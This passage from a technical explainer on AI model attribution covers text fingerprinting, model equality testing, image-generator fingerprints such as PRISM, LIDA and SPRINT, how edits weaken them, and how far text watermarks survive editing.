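A finite list of candidate models avoids this problem. For each model, the investigator needs only a finite set of "tell-tale" texts, one to rule out each rival that can produce only some of that model's texts. This is of limited use for language models, because nearly any of them could produce nearly any text, and they differ mainly in how often they produce it.

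For that case, the paper gives a counterexample with two models that both write rows of x's. One writes an even number of x's half the time, and the other does so one time in six. Since both can write a row of any length, an adversary can present one x, then two, then three, and so on for either model. This sequence contains every possible text but doesn't depend on how often each model writes them, so no method can tell the models apart.

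This conclusion depends on the adversary's control of the order. If the texts instead arrive as the models would normally produce them, an even row is 3 times as probable under the first model as under the second, and an odd row is 0.6 times as probable. In twenty rows from the first model, a typical result is ten even and ten odd:

likelihood ratio = 3¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 357

Twenty ordinary samples can thus strongly favour one model over another even when the two are not identifiable in Gold's sense. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that, with this kind of sampling, the frequencies would eventually reveal the model. They still call unlimited data the most favourable setting for an investigator, and infer that attribution must also fail with less data. That doesn't follow, because in their setting the investigator gets unlimited texts but doesn't learn how often each one occurs, which is the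 information attribution methods use. Their result applies better to cases where someone deliberately controls which outputs the investigator sees.

Practical attribution requires only a probability for each candidate on a finite list, with some probability reserved for a source that isn't on it. Suppose an investigator starts with 60% for Claude, 10% for Kimi K3 and 30% for all other sources, and the judge, Fable 5.2, names Anthropic. If the judge gives that answer for 99.3% of Claude's texts, 89% of Kimi K3's and about 10% of those from other sources, the probabilities become 83% for Claude, 12% for Kimi K3 and 4% for the rest. The answer makes the other sources much less likely but Kimi K3 slightly more likely than before.

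The list itself is a harder problem. Cebrian and colleagues count possible candidates as

candidates = closed models + open models × (1 + datasets)

which allows for fine-tuning each open model on any one dataset. This number passed 30,000 by 2025 and had been doubling about every six months. Most of these combinations may never have existed, so the count says little about how likely an unlisted source is in a particular dispute. Computing power is also a smaller obstacle than the authors suggest. By their own optimistic estimate, scoring a text of 100,000 tokens under every known model would take a leading supercomputer 1.3 seconds. The investigator would more likely be unable to run the closed models at all.

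### Questioning a running model

If a suspected model is available, an investigator can choose prompts that bring out its differences from other models. This raises d, the average evidence per token in the earlier formula. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) does this for applications that don't disclose which model they use. It sends as few as eight fixed questions, and a trained network classifies the question–answer pairs as coming from one of 42 model versions, with over 95% accuracy.

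A question helps identify a model if different models answer it differently but the same model answers it similarly in different applications. An application can affect the answers by adding its own instructions, retrieving documents or changing how randomly the model picks words. Questions about the model itself, such as the size of its training set, can work even if the answers are invented, because they tend to differ between versions. Asking for the model's name is unreliable. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind.

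One version of LLMmap can also handle models outside the list of 42. It turns a model's answers into a signature instead of choosing a name. The signature is a list of numbers that an investigator can compare with stored signatures. Adding a new model requires only storing its signature, not retraining the network.

Recognising a known version is easier than tracing a modified model to its origin. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on 22 derived models, with eight questions per model, and ranked each one's possible parents by similarity. The true parent came first for only 5 of the 22 and was in the top three for 11. The paper instead proposes a fingerprint based on how a model's output probabilities respond to perturbations, but a service may not provide those probabilities.

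A customer may have a narrower question, such as whether a service really runs the open model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples. The investigator sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The test then measures how similar the outputs are within and between the two samples:

difference = average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

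One simple measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two outputs have the same character or token. If this averages 0.30 within each of two samples but 0.22 between them, the difference between the samples is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. Identical models would give a value near zero. To judge whether 0.16 could be chance, the investigator can shuffle the outputs between the two samples many times and recompute the difference each time. If it reaches 0.16 in fewer than 1% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

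A later test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), needs one output from the service for each prompt, but typically 100 from the trusted copy. It uses the copy's token probabilities to rank the service's output against the copy's outputs. Over many prompts, every rank should be equally common if the two models are the same. The models or their settings differ if the service's outputs cluster at one end of the ranking.

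Neither test identifies the model behind a service that fails. The service may be running a different model, or it may have added hidden instructions to the right one or compressed it to save money. A pass is also weak evidence if the samples are small, since the test may have missed a real difference.

A developer can make identification easier by planting a fingerprint in the model before release. Pasquini and colleagues describe one method, in which the developer trains the model to give particular responses to a secret set of trigger prompts. To check a suspected copy, the developer sends it those prompts and looks for those responses. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right response to each trigger, and the triggers were independent, its chance of matching all of three triggers would be one in a billion.

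Planted responses are therefore potentially far stronger evidence than writing style, but only of ownership. If they survive fine-tuning, a positive result shows that a model descends from the owner's, but not which descendant it is. They also appear only in response to the triggers, so an ordinary briefing or essay wouldn't contain them.

### From the service to the edited text

All these tests identify a model that is running now, but a disputed text was written earlier, and the provider may have replaced or withdrawn the model since then. A stored LLMmap signature doesn't solve this, because it records a model's answers to LLMmap's own questions and can't be compared with a bus-route briefing.

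If the candidates and the original prompt are still available, an investigator can compare the candidates more directly. In the briefing example, the consultant may still have the five points she gave model A. The investigator could have each candidate write 100 drafts from those points and look for choices that editing tends to preserve. If model A adds an argument about parking in 30 of its drafts and a rival does so in 2, finding that argument in the briefing would by itself favour model A over the rival by 15 to 1. Model B's polishing would barely weaken this evidence, because the argument survives a change of wording.

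Comparing answers to the same prompt also helps after editing. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of answers to the same prompt from that of each fully paraphrased answer, accuracy rose from 58% to 75%. When they had also removed surface cues, it rose from 42% to 59%. The comparison answers had apparently been edited in the same way as the test answers, so the gain might be smaller for a document with an unknown editing history.

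A guessed prompt is riskier. Suppose the consultant had asked for a paragraph on parking, but the investigator unknowingly left this request out of the guessed prompt. Every candidate would have included the parking argument in response to her real prompt, so its presence would not help identify the model, yet the comparison would still favour model A by 15 to 1. The investigator should therefore repeat the comparison with several plausible prompts and rely only on differences that persist across them.

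## Recognising the model behind an image, before and after editing

The evidence of which model made an image is in its pixel values, mostly in differences too small to see. Investigators can use it to identify the model very reliably while the image is unaltered, but several of the most accurate methods fail after changes that nobody would notice.

### Where the traces come from

Most image generators work out a picture on a small grid and then enlarge it. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise in a compressed version of the image, removes the noise step by step, and passes the result to a decoder, a network that turns it into pixels. Each enlargement, or upsampling, fills in values between the existing ones. If it averages neighbours, a row of 10, 20, 40 becomes 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, and every second value is exactly halfway between the values on either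 side. Later layers obscure such patterns but don't necessarily remove them, and different decoders leave different patterns.

Training also matters, because it sets the decoder's weights. In *One for All*, Fei, Dai and colleagues tested how well they could tell apart four generators, which were versions of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 trained on either human faces or animals. AUROC averaged 82% for generators with the same design but different training data, and 94% for those with different designs but the same training data. Design therefore seems to leave a stronger trace than training data, though four generators are a small sample.

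In one direction of the same test, CLIP, a general-purpose image network not designed for attribution, perfectly separated StyleGAN2's animals from its human faces. It scored only 30% when given human faces from both StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, because it had recognised the subjects of the images rather than the generators. Methods that make this mistake will score well on a benchmark in which each generator produces different subjects. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) avoids the problem by giving every generator the same prompts. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that current methods perform consistently poorly on subjects missing from their training data, so many of them probably still rely on content.

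### From camera noise to frequency patterns

The oldest method comes from camera identification. Small manufacturing flaws make some pixels of a camera's sensor slightly more sensitive than others, so every photograph from that camera carries the same faint pattern. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for a similar pattern in images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. They used a denoising filter to estimate the picture's content and subtracted it:

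residual = image − denoised image

They assumed that each residual is the sum of a fixed fingerprint and random noise. Averaging the residuals of many images from one generator cancels most of the noise and leaves the fingerprint. With 512 images, the noise shrinks by a factor of √512, or about 23. To test a new image, they compared its residual with each stored fingerprint:

correlation = sum over all pixels of (residual × fingerprint)

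Both patterns were shifted to an average of zero and scaled to the same overall strength before being multiplied, so an unrelated fingerprint gives a correlation near zero. Choosing the closest fingerprint identified the right source for 90.3% of images from 20 GANs and two cameras, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. The main confusion was between two settings of StarGAN that share one set of weights.

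Noise averaging is now mostly of historical interest. *Boon or Bane* (2026) found that the noise in AI-generated images is not predominantly additive, which contradicts the method's assumption. On a later benchmark, Fei and colleagues measured 55% accuracy for noise averaging and 99% for their own method.

Traces that repeat at regular intervals are easier to see after a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves with different spacings. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) applied one to the averaged residuals of 1,000 images per generator and found strong peaks for every GAN it examined. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, turned frequencies into a compact signature that needs no denoising and no access to the model:

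1. Split the image into its red, green and blue channels and apply a Fourier transform to each.
2. Divide the frequencies into 64 rings, from broad shapes at the centre to fine detail at the edge.
3. For each ring, record the average strength of the waves and a summary of their phase, which describes how the waves line up.
4. Join the results into 3 × 64 × 2 = 384 numbers.
5. Use linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that differ most between models relative to their spread within each model, to choose a source.

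Ricco and colleagues tested PRISM on 36,000 images that six generators had made from 40 prompts. Each short prompt had a longer version, and both versions went into the same half of the test so that PRISM couldn't succeed by recognising a scene. It named the right generator for 92.0% of images, compared with 16.7% for guessing. On four older collections, its accuracy was between 76.3% and 88.5%. Some of those collections contain JPEG or WebP files, which discard fine detail to save space. If the generators' images were in different formats, the frequencies could reflect the format instead of the generator.

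An investigator can also use the candidate model itself. A latent diffusion model has an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image and the decoder that expands it again. The investigator passes the disputed image through each candidate's autoencoder and measures how much it changes:

reconstruction error = difference between the image and decoder(encoder(image))

An image made by a particular decoder should change little when that model's autoencoder encodes and decodes it again, because it already consists of patterns the decoder can produce. But a plain sky changes little in any autoencoder, so only the differences in how much the image changes between candidate autoencoders are informative. This method can't distinguish models that share an autoencoder, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and companies with closed models don't usually release their autoencoders.

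The evidence for using reconstruction error is weak even for detecting AI images. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, tested AEROBLADE, a detector based on reconstruction error, on eight generators. It was 48.8% accurate at separating AI images from real ones, about the same as guessing, and only 53–55% accurate on the two Stable Diffusion versions. Comparing the errors of candidate models might work better, since it wouldn't need one threshold for every image.

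### Classifiers and reference images

The simplest modern approach is to train an image network on labelled examples so that it learns to find the traces each model leaves. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) trained 14 attribution methods on 1,000 images from each of twelve face generators. A standard image network was the most accurate, at 98.5%, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

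Like their text equivalents, such classifiers must choose a listed source even when the true one is missing. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a study of synthetic faces, notes that researchers often treat naming a known generator and rejecting an unknown one as the same task. Researchers can test both with *WILD* (2025), which has 1,000 images from each of ten commercial generators for training and 1,000 from each of ten others that appear only in testing.

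New generators appear so often that retraining is also a burden. Wang and colleagues therefore treat attribution as retrieval. Their system, LIDA, stores a few reference images from each generator and attributes a disputed image to the source of the most similar one. Adding a generator requires only a few new examples and briefly adjusting the network.

LIDA compares the least significant part of each pixel value. Each pixel has red, green and blue levels from 0 to 255, stored as eight binary digits, and LIDA keeps only the last three digits of each. It then sets the level to 0 if all three digits are zero, as they are for 200, and to 255 otherwise, as for 201. This removes most of the visible scene and leaves a noise-like pattern.

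With ten reference images per generator, LIDA's closest match was right for 54.0% of images from eight generators and a set of real photographs, where guessing would score 11.1%. It recognised 98.5% of images from BigGAN, the only GAN in the test, but only 24% from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13% from Wukong, a model so similar to Stable Diffusion that an earlier study had merged the two. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when the only choices were real, GAN, Midjourney or another diffusion model, and was 88.3% for telling AI-generated images from real ones in the same collection. Ten examples per generator are therefore enough to tell that an image is AI-generated and roughly what kind of model made it, but often not which model.

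For verification, where only one model is suspected, Fei and colleagues trained a system without any AI-generated images. They passed real photographs through decoders assembled at random from different upsampling methods and other components. These parts could be combined into more than 1.6 trillion designs. The system learned to tell whether two photographs had gone through the same decoder. To test a suspected model, it compares the disputed image with 100 images from that model.

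The system's average AUROC was 94% on one collection of unseen generators and 83% on another. The second collection contained more recent and more closely related models, and the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong were only 76% and 78%. This is still a considerable advance on an earlier verification system, which scored no better than chance on both collections. But even the 94% figure is an average over one-to-one comparisons and doesn't give the false positive rate, which would be needed to support an accusation.

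### SPRINT and its secret pixels

All these methods are public, so anyone can aim edits at the features they examine. *SPRINT* (Secret Pixel Reconstruction fingerprINTing; Yao and Juarez, 2025) makes this harder by keeping part of the test secret.

A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 values, three for each pixel. For each candidate generator, the person running the test uses a secret key to select 32 of them. A network then learns, from that generator's images alone, to predict those 32 values from the image as a whole. The score is

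error for candidate j = average of (predicted value − actual value)² over j's 32 secret values

SPRINT picks the candidate with the lowest error. The row of pixels at the start of this section shows why this can work. A network that has learned the averaging rule would correctly predict 15 between 10 and 20, but it would make larger errors on images from a generator with a different rule. Predicting only a few values keeps the score sensitive to such rules. If the network had to rebuild the whole picture, its score would mostly reflect general features such as the layout of a face.

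SPRINT was 99.17% accurate on the same twelve generators as in *Smudged Fingerprints*. A harder test used six versions of StyleGAN2 that differed only in the number of training photographs and in how the developers varied those photographs during training. SPRINT still identified the right version for 98.83% of images. A method that uses 63 frequency statistics fell from 93.6% on the twelve generators to 63.0% on the six versions, while the standard network still scored 98.4%. SPRINT is therefore barely more accurate than the standard network on unedited images, but it has a clearer advantage on edited ones.

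SPRINT can also check whether an image came from one suspected model. In an open-set test, Yao and Juarez trained it on one StyleGAN2 version and set the threshold using only that version's images. They then tested it on images from the other five versions. AUROC averaged 99.30%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the right version's images, it wrongly accepted 2.2% of the other versions' images, for a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 2.2, or about 43. If one image in a hundred came from the suspected version, an accepted image would have only a 30% chance of having come from it.

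The 2.2% is also an average, and most of the false acceptances came from a few pairs of versions, particularly pairs that differed mainly in the number of training photographs. As with Claude and Kimi K3, the rate for the version that might realistically have made the image instead matters more than the average.

These results all come from pictures of faces at one small size. The method requires many sample images from every candidate model. Yao and Juarez consider it unsuitable for images from anywhere on the internet, where the list of possible sources is unknown or very large.

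### What ordinary alterations do

In the SPRINT study, Yao and Juarez reran seven of the methods from *Smudged Fingerprints* and measured how often light edits changed a correct answer. They saved images as JPEGs at quality 95 out of 100, shrank them to 90% and enlarged them again, or blurred them slightly. They chose these settings to keep the picture looking almost the same. The table shows SPRINT and four of the seven methods.

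| Method | Accuracy before editing | Correct answers lost after JPEG | Correct answers lost after resizing | Correct answers lost after blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINT | 99.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Standard image network | 98.4% | 35.5% | 48.4% | 39.6% |
| 63 frequency statistics | 93.6% | 44.3% | 87.3% | 65.9% |
| Frequencies averaged in rings | 80.1% | 38.0% | 93.1% | 60.3% |
| Pixel differences from real photographs | 64.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

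**JPEG compression** stores fine detail less precisely than broad shapes, and much of the evidence is in the fine detail. Saving images at JPEG quality 95 lowers the standard network's accuracy from 98.4% to roughly 63%. Everyday JPEG files often use lower settings, so real losses may be larger. Compression does not harm every method this much. In Marra and colleagues' original experiment, saving the GAN images at the same quality lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.1%.

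**Resizing** harms most of these methods more, because it calculates new pixel values from groups of old ones, which changes the relations between neighbouring pixels. The ring method's accuracy falls from 80% to about 6%, below the 8.3% expected from guessing. PRISM also averages frequencies in rings, so it may have the same weakness, although its phase information could behave differently.

The traces survive these edits, since SPRINT can still detect them. The other methods fail because they rely on features that the edits have changed. Training on edited images might therefore help, as it did when Armstrong retrained a text classifier on paraphrases. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* tests whether such training carries over to other edits. It trains its method on unedited images and medium-strength versions of six edits, then tests it on weaker and stronger versions and on new kinds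 of edits. Each image receives only one edit, though, while images in circulation have often had several.

Neither of Yao and Juarez's studies tested cropping, screenshots, colour changes or images from social platforms. How each method works suggests what to expect.

**Cropping** shifts the picture relative to a fingerprint that has a fixed position. If someone removes three columns from the left, every pixel of the residual lines up with the wrong part of the stored pattern, and the correlation can fall to near zero. The investigator can try other alignments, but each attempt adds a chance of a false match. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 possible shifts. If the attempts were independent, the highest score from chance alone would be about 4.2 standard deviations, so a score that would be convincing at a known position could be due to chance. The strength of each frequency changes much less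 when a picture shifts, which favours methods like PRISM. SPRINT may be vulnerable because its secret values have fixed positions and its networks were trained on images of one size.

**Screenshots** usually combine resizing with cropping, and sometimes with compression. Platforms often do the same to uploads. If images went through both the JPEG compression and the resizing in the table, and the losses were independent, the standard network would keep about a third (0.645 × 0.516) of its correct answers. This is only a rough guide, because the losses probably aren't independent and a platform's settings may be harsher.

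Most evidence from social media concerns AI detection. Yao and Juarez cite earlier detectors that stayed about 90% accurate on compressed, social-media-style images from one GAN, but this doesn't show whether anyone could have identified the GAN. The closest evidence on attribution comes from LIDA's second test, which used a collection that includes images gathered from the sharing site Civitai and from Midjourney. LIDA was right for 62.3% of images overall, compared with 9.1% for guessing. The test counted DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney as one source, and LIDA was right for 54.3% of the images in that group.

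**Colour retouching** affects methods differently. Brightening a whole picture evenly or raising its contrast should barely change a noise correlation, because the calculation removes the average and the overall scale. Retouching one area, or pushing bright areas to pure white, can destroy part of the pattern. The low digits that LIDA uses are more sensitive. Adding 1 to every value turns 200 into 201, which changes that pixel in the pattern from black to fully bright, and turns 207 into 208, which does the opposite. If the low digits are evenly distributed, this change flips a quarter of the pattern, though it is too small to see. Wang and colleagues tested robustness to JPEG compression and blur, and report good resistance to compression and more damage from blur.

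### When someone wants the wrong answer

Deliberate edits can disrupt attribution more than accidental ones. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, people who knew exactly how a method worked could usually stop it from identifying the correct generator for more than 80% of images, without visibly damaging them. Getting an image attributed to a chosen wrong generator was harder, and without access to the method this succeeded for at most about a quarter of images. SPRINT reduced the success rates of both attacks to around 1% or less, as long as its key stayed secret.

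Better methods can't remove this risk entirely. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves an exact limit for any method that examines only the image. Suppose a test should accept images from model A and reject images from model B, even after someone has edited B's images within certain bounds. Then

largest possible gap in acceptance rates = smallest possible distance between A's images and the edited images from B

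The distance is 0 if the two sets of images are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If editing can reduce it to 0.05, a test that accepts 90% of A's images must also accept at least 85% of the best-disguised images from B. The likelihood ratio for an accepted image is then at most 90 ÷ 85, or about 1.06. The theorem shows that a good score on unedited images can't rule out forgery, but it doesn't show how close current methods are to the limit, because the distance is unknown for real generators.

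Yao also shows that AI output in general can be easier to imitate than the output of a particular generator, because the general category covers many models. AI detection and model attribution can therefore differ in robustness.

### One inpainted region, or two generators

Suppose someone takes a real photograph and asks model A to replace a parked car with a tree that fills 15% of the picture. The editing tool determines how much of the picture carries model A's trace. Some tools paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the selected area, so only the tree carries the trace. Others pass the entire picture through model A's decoder, which can leave a trace across all of it.

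Fei and colleagues trained their system to recognise decoders from photographs that the decoders had merely reconstructed, and it could then recognise them in generated pictures too. A correct match with model A might therefore mean that the model generated the scene, or only that a photograph passed through its decoder while someone replaced a car.

If the trace is confined to the tree, a whole-image test dilutes it. The old correlation method makes the effect easy to calculate. Let n be the number of pixels, r the average correlation where the trace is present, and a the share of the area that carries it. By chance, an unrelated fingerprint gives correlations that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √n. Measured in those standard deviations, the scores are

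score on the whole image = a × r × √n

score on the region alone = √a × r × √n

The region alone has fewer pixels, but none of them weaken the evidence. In a 256 × 256 image, √n is 256, so if r is 0.02, a picture that comes entirely from one model scores 5.1. The table compares the photograph with a composite that is 50% from model A, 35% from model B and 15% photograph.

| Picture and source | Share of area | Score on the whole image | Score on the region alone |
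|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a tree by model A | 15% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Composite, model A's part | 50% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Composite, model B's part | 35% | 1.8 | 3.0 |

A whole-image test of the photograph would probably identify no model, including model A, if it were allowed to abstain. On the composite, it would tend to identify model A and miss model B. Model B's score of 1.8 is too low to establish its involvement, because at least one of ten uninvolved models would reach 1.8 by chance 31% of the time. Model B's region scores 3.0 when tested alone, which reduces that chance to about 1%. The tree scores only 2.0 even when tested alone, and at least one of ten uninvolved models would reach that score about a fifth of the time.

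The figures assume that each part keeps its original size and alignment and that its trace is equally strong everywhere. People who make composites usually resize or move the parts, which would weaken the correlations. Newer methods combine evidence differently, so they won't follow these formulas exactly, but small regions should be difficult for them too.

Finding the right region is therefore worth the effort, but the boundary needn't be perfect. If the investigator marks all of model B's part plus the photographed 15%, model B's score falls from 3.0 to 2.5. If the extra area came from model A, the region would also contain evidence for that model.

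Camera noise can help locate a generated region without knowing which model made it. A photograph should carry its sensor's noise pattern throughout, so a gap in the pattern suggests that someone replaced that area. Marra and colleagues describe this as an established use of camera fingerprints, but leave finding GAN-generated parts within real photographs to future work. The method needs other photographs from the same camera, and *Boon or Bane* notes that AI-enhanced smartphone photography makes identification by sensor noise harder. A gap would show where an edit occurred but not whether a model made it, because blurring or painting by hand can also destroy the pattern.

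A composite of images from two generators has no camera noise, so an investigator can't find the join by looking for where that noise is missing. The investigator would have to run an attribution method on many small areas and look for places where the result changes. Results on small areas are noisy, and the methods above were trained on complete images, so their published accuracy can't be applied to small areas.

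### An image that passes through a second model

If model A generates a street scene and model B enlarges it to poster size, model B recalculates every pixel, so its trace covers the whole image and model A's may survive only faintly. Fei and colleagues' reconstructed photographs again suggest that a method will tend to identify the last model, since a single pass through a decoder leaves a recognisable trace. Their experiment doesn't show how much of an earlier generator's trace remains, because the original images were photographs.

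If a closed-set classifier's candidate list includes model A, which generated the image, but not model B, which edited it, the classifier may name neither, since model B's changes could make the image resemble another candidate's output. Testing this would require images generated by one known model and edited by another, with each pair of models used in both orders. Each answer would be scored against both the first model and the last, as Tripto and colleagues did for paraphrased text. Reconstruction error could be tested in the same way. A low error for model B's autoencoder would show that its decoder can reproduce the image closely, but not which model composed the scene.

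Sometimes the earlier model produces text rather than an image. Many image services have a language model expand the user's request into a detailed description, which an image generator then turns into a picture. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model can be identified from the picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o described the same 10,000 images, and an image generator made new pictures from the descriptions.

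A text classifier identified the right language model for 99.7% of the descriptions, and for more than 95% after another model had paraphrased them. The best result from the pictures was 49.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2 for the identified model, which is almost useless for a single image. Tao and colleagues attribute the loss to the image generators, which failed to reproduce many of the differences in detail, colour and layout between the descriptions. If a dispute is about which language model devised the scene, the saved prompt is far better evidence than the picture.

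## Watermarks and how much editing they survive

Unlike a passive fingerprint, a watermark is added deliberately. Its designer can set its strength and calculate how often unmarked text would show it by chance. However, it works only for models whose developers choose to add one, and editing can weaken it because it lies entirely in the wording or pixels.

### The green-list method

Many text watermarks build on a design that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A common version works as follows:

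1. Before the model picks a token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a share g of the vocabulary on a "green" list. The same key and preceding token always produce the same list.
3. The software multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, rescales all the probabilities to add up to one, and lets the model pick as usual.
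4. To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the list at each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model.

Suppose g is 0.25 and the factor is 3. If green tokens start with a quarter of the probability, they end up with (0.25 × 3) ÷ (0.25 × 3 + 0.75) = 50%. But if one red token has 99% of the probability, the green share only rises from 1% to 3%. Text that allows few choices of wording, such as mathematics or code, therefore carries a weaker watermark.

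Text written without the key contains green tokens about a quarter of the time. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − gT) ÷ √(T × g × (1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total, so gT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation. In 400 tokens, chance gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 8.7. Marked text with a green rate of 50% has about 200 green tokens and scores 11.5. Unmarked text would score above a threshold of 4 roughly once in 30,000 tests.

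### How editing dilutes the count

A replacement word is green only by chance. If a share s of the marked tokens survives, the expected score is 11.5 × s, which reaches the threshold of 4 when s is 35%. At that share, about half of texts would still score below the threshold, because individual scores vary around the average. About half the marked tokens must survive for the mark to be detected 95% of the time.

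Scattered edits weaken the watermark more than the same number of edits in one block. Each list depends on the preceding token, so replacing one token also spoils the check on the next. If someone replaces a share e of the tokens at scattered positions, a token and its predecessor both survive with probability (1 − e)², which is 35% when e is 41%. A continuous block of edits spoils the check on only the first token after it, so the block must cover about 65% of the text to have the same effect.

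| Length of marked text | Score before editing | Scattered replacements that lower it to 4 | Replaced block that lowers it to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5.8 | 17% | 31% |
| 400 tokens | 11.5 | 41% | 65% |
| 1,600 tokens | 23.1 | 58% | 83% |

Deleting text weakens the watermark less than replacing text does, because deletion adds no unmarked words. A run of 48 marked tokens scores 4 on its own, so an editor could cut 88% of the 400-token text before the score fell to 4.

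*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* proposes using a single fixed list for every position, so that scattered edits do no more damage than the same number of edits in one block. But the marked model then overuses the same words everywhere, which makes the list easier to infer and the mark easier to fake. Making each list depend on more context makes the list harder to infer and the mark harder to fake, but scattered edits then do more damage. If each list depended on the four preceding tokens, scattered edits to 19% of the 400-token text would lower the score to 4.

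Splicing a watermarked passage into a longer text can hide the watermark without damaging it. If 100 marked tokens sit inside a 1,000-token document, the whole document scores 1.8, but the passage alone scores 5.8. *ByteMark* (2026), which presents a watermark meant to work across different language models, suggests searching for the highest-scoring window in text that may have been edited. This requires recalibrating the threshold, because testing many windows makes a high score more likely to occur by chance.

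### SynthID-Text and textGrain

A green list makes some words more likely at each position. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. A model often has several acceptable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, it picks using the key and the few preceding words instead.

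SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament between candidates. In a one-round version, the software draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities, uses the key and context to give each a score of 0 or 1, and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, and "grey" scores 1 while "overcast" scores 0. "Grey" is chosen unless both draws are "overcast", so its probability rises to 75%. In another context the scores may be reversed, which lowers the probability of "grey" to 25%. Averaged over all possible scores, each word still appears half the time. Someone with the key can recompute the scores, which average 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.625 for marked choices like this one. Several rounds, each with its own scores, add more evidence per word.

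OpenAI released its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. It also preserves the average probability of each word. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, gives an example with two equally likely words. Half the possible keys raise the first word's probability to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, but once a developer has fixed a key, repeated answers become less varied, and a stronger mark generally reduces variety more. textGrain measures this loss as a reduction in entropy, which is how unpredictable each choice is, and keeps the reduction within a budget.

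### Measured survival

In its own tests, OpenAI set a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Editing reduced detection more than the green-list example suggests. According to 樊, replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

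A rough calculation suggests why. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations. Detecting 92% of texts at that threshold implies an average score of about 3.7, far below the 11.5 in the example. The two edited results imply averages of 2.7 and 1.4. Both drops are roughly what would happen if each word's mark depended on that word and the two or three before it. Synonym swaps also affect exactly the words where the model had a choice, which may explain part of the loss.

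At these rates, the detector is 92 times as likely to flag marked text as unmarked text before editing, 66 times as likely after the lighter edit and 17 times as likely after the heavier one. A detected mark is therefore still useful evidence after a quarter of the words have changed. Failing to detect a mark at that point is not useful evidence, because the detector finds no mark in 83% of marked texts and 99% of unmarked texts.

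Some studies report much better survival than textGrain, but the difference may be smaller than it appears because they use a different measure. *ByteMark* tested a green-list mark and SynthID-Text by deleting 15% of the words or inserting random tokens equal to 15% of the text, and the AUROC of both marks stayed above 95%. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 95% corresponds to detecting only about half of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. By the same calculation, textGrain's 66% detection rate after the lighter edit corresponds to an AUROC of about 97%.

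Paraphrasing is harder for a watermark to survive because it can replace nearly every word. Some methods therefore put the mark in the meaning of sentences instead of the choice of tokens. *SAMark* (2026) tested such a method against seven token-based and three meaning-based watermarks. After one form of whole-document paraphrasing, the method detected 88.1% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. That result comes from one model and one set of book-based texts. Most of the other methods failed under the most extreme paraphrasing.

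All these tests used automatic edits, so we have to estimate the effect of human editing. If a person replaced scattered tokens, the 400-token green-list example would score 7.4 after a 20% edit, 4.2 after 40% and 1.0 after 70%, the average share that *Beemo*'s editors changed. People often rewrite whole sentences and leave others alone, which would preserve more of the mark. A weaker mark like textGrain's would probably disappear sooner.

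### Reading an identity from the mark

A mark can identify its source if each provider has its own key. An investigator tests the text with every key and looks for a high score. Each extra key adds another chance of a false match, so the threshold has to rise. The table shows this rise for the 400-token green-list example, with the overall chance of a false match held at about one in 30,000.

| Possible identities | Threshold | Marked tokens that must survive | Scattered replacements it can withstand |
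|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 35% | 41% |
| 10 providers | 4.5 | 39% | 38% |
| 1 million users | 6.5 | 56% | 25% |
| 4.3 billion users | 7.7 | 67% | 18% |

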